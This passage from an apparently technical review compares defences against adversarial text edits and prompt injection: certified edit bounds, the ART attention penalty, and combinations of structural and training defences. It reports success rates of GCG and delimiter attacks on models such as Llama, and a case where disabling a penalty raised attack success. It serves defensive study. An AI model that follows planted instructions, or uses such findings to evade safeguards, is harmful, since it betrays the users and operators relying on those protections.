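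That shift is a problem for the usual way of measuring changes, which compares two inputs position by position. Their method lines the two sequences up first, allowing gaps, and then adds up the differences. The classifier is a convolutional network, which applies the same small window of weights all along the text, so one edit affects only the few windows that contain it. This lets them bound how much one edit can change the lead of class y over class z:

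G = M(E) × M(K₁) × … × M(Kₗ) × ‖w_y − w_z‖

M(E) is the most one edit can change the character vectors. For a replacement, this is the distance between the two characters' vectors, and for an insertion or deletion, it is the length of one vector. Each M(K) is the most a layer can magnify the change. The last term compares the output weights of the two classes. The number of certified edits is the lead divided by G, rounded down. With G = 1, a lead of 2.6 certifies two edits and a lead of 0.9 certifies none.

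The method's main advantage over earlier ones is speed:

| Method | Covers insertions and deletions | Type of guarantee | Runs of the network per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | No | Certain | Up to tens of thousands |
| Averaging over random edits | Yes | Probabilistic | Many |
| Lipschitz bound | Yes | Certain | One |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that it is between ten thousand and ten million times faster than existing methods. The certificates are weak, however. On AG-News, a set of news stories in four topics, the classifier was correct and certified on 38.8 percent of stories for one edit and 13.9 percent for two. The four topics are equally common, so a useless program that always gave the same answer would be correct and certified on 25 percent of stories for any number of edits, which is higher than the classifier's score for two.

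### A faster way to train text classifiers

Attackers usually replace whole words, which normally takes more than two edits. *ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) defends against such attacks by training BERT, an older transformer often used for classification, to have less sensitive attention. It is a training-time defence because it leaves the architecture unchanged.

For each attention layer, they compute an upper bound on how much each number in the output can change when each number in the input changes. They add up all these bounds to get a penalty R and train on

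(1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × R

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The calculation needs no attacked examples, which is why it is fast. The table shows results on IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews. The last three columns give accuracy under standard attacks that swap words for similar ones or alter their spelling.

| Training | Minutes per epoch | Accuracy, no attack | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
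|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.5 | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| PGD | 45.6 | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| FreeLB | 20.4 | 93.0% | 29.0% | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 49.5 | 93.2% | 45.3% | 40.6% | 36.6% |
| DSRM | 13.2 | 93.4% | 56.3% | 54.1% | 67.2% |
| ART | 4.5 | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 78.3% |

PGD, FreeLB and FreeLB++ are forms of adversarial training that perturb the token vectors, while DSRM estimates the effect of an attack without generating one. ART is more than ten times faster than PGD and FreeLB++, but only about 4.5 times faster than FreeLB and three times faster than DSRM. Bouri and colleagues' claim that ART is more than ten times faster than adversarial methods therefore does not hold for all of them. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, ART's accuracy under the three attacks was between 42 and 65 percent, compared with 4 to 11 percent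 for ordinary training.

These gains are large, but Bouri and colleagues measured them using standard attacks on a classifier. They didn't design an attack to defeat their penalty or test ART on models that generate text.

Their only direct comparison of structure and training is on images. With a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, ART was 48.3 percent accurate under a gradient attack. LipsFormer, which builds limits on sensitivity into the network, scored 4.2 percent, and the same transformer with no defence scored 22.4 percent. The attack took only two steps and was too weak to measure how robust any of the three is, since even the undefended transformer kept some of its accuracy. When Yang and colleagues used a stronger attack of the same size, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero.

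### What combining them adds

Adding adversarial training to a structural defence can help a great deal. An attacker using GCG with access to the weights of Penman's model succeeded on 72 percent of 50 test items. After 300 steps of adversarial training, the same kind of attack succeeded on 14 percent. The training adjusted only the small added networks and left the original model frozen, so the model's behaviour on unmarked text could not get worse.

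Adding structure to training can also reduce attack success further. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Llama with GCG, the success rate was 50.7 percent on the original model, 3.2 percent after training alone and 1.4 percent with both training and structure. For an attack that optimises the text on both sides of the planted instruction, the three figures were 48.4, 19.7 and 1.6 percent. Training alone generalised well to the first gradient attack but badly to the second, and adding the structure brought both success rates below 2 percent. In Kariyappa and Suh's experiments, too, the lowest success rates on the two larger models came from combining signals in every layer with preference training.

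The benefits of structure and training don't simply add up, though. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the attention penalty after training, attacks on Llama succeeded 72 percent of the time on the familiar test, more than twice the rate for the original model. The penalty had probably hidden the planted instructions so well during training that the rest of the network never learned to resist them. If so, a document that the software wrongly labelled as trusted could be more dangerous to this model than to one with no defence. A developer could reduce the risk by including some mislabelled attacks in the training data, so that the rest of the network also learns to resist them.

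Structure may add less when the training method is strong enough. *SecPO* (2026), which builds on SecAlign and doesn't change the network, reports that GCG succeeded 5.8 percent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B after adversarial training with its new objective, compared with 8.7 percent with SecAlign's. An attack aimed at the delimiters succeeded slightly more often with the new objective, at 10.6 percent compared with 9.7. These rates are lower than the 14 percent for Penman's combined defence, but the models, test items and training all differ, so they don't show that training alone is better. Applying *SecPO*'s training to a model with role signals in every layer would be more informative than another comparison between finished defences. Zverev and colleagues likewise suggest combining their rotation with training on attacks, but haven't tested it.

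The controlled comparisons all use models with 360 million to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Larger models are still vulnerable despite their size and ordinary safety training. Penman cites a 2026 benchmark on which frontier models, including some trained specifically to resist injected instructions, followed them in 31 to 92 percent of cases.
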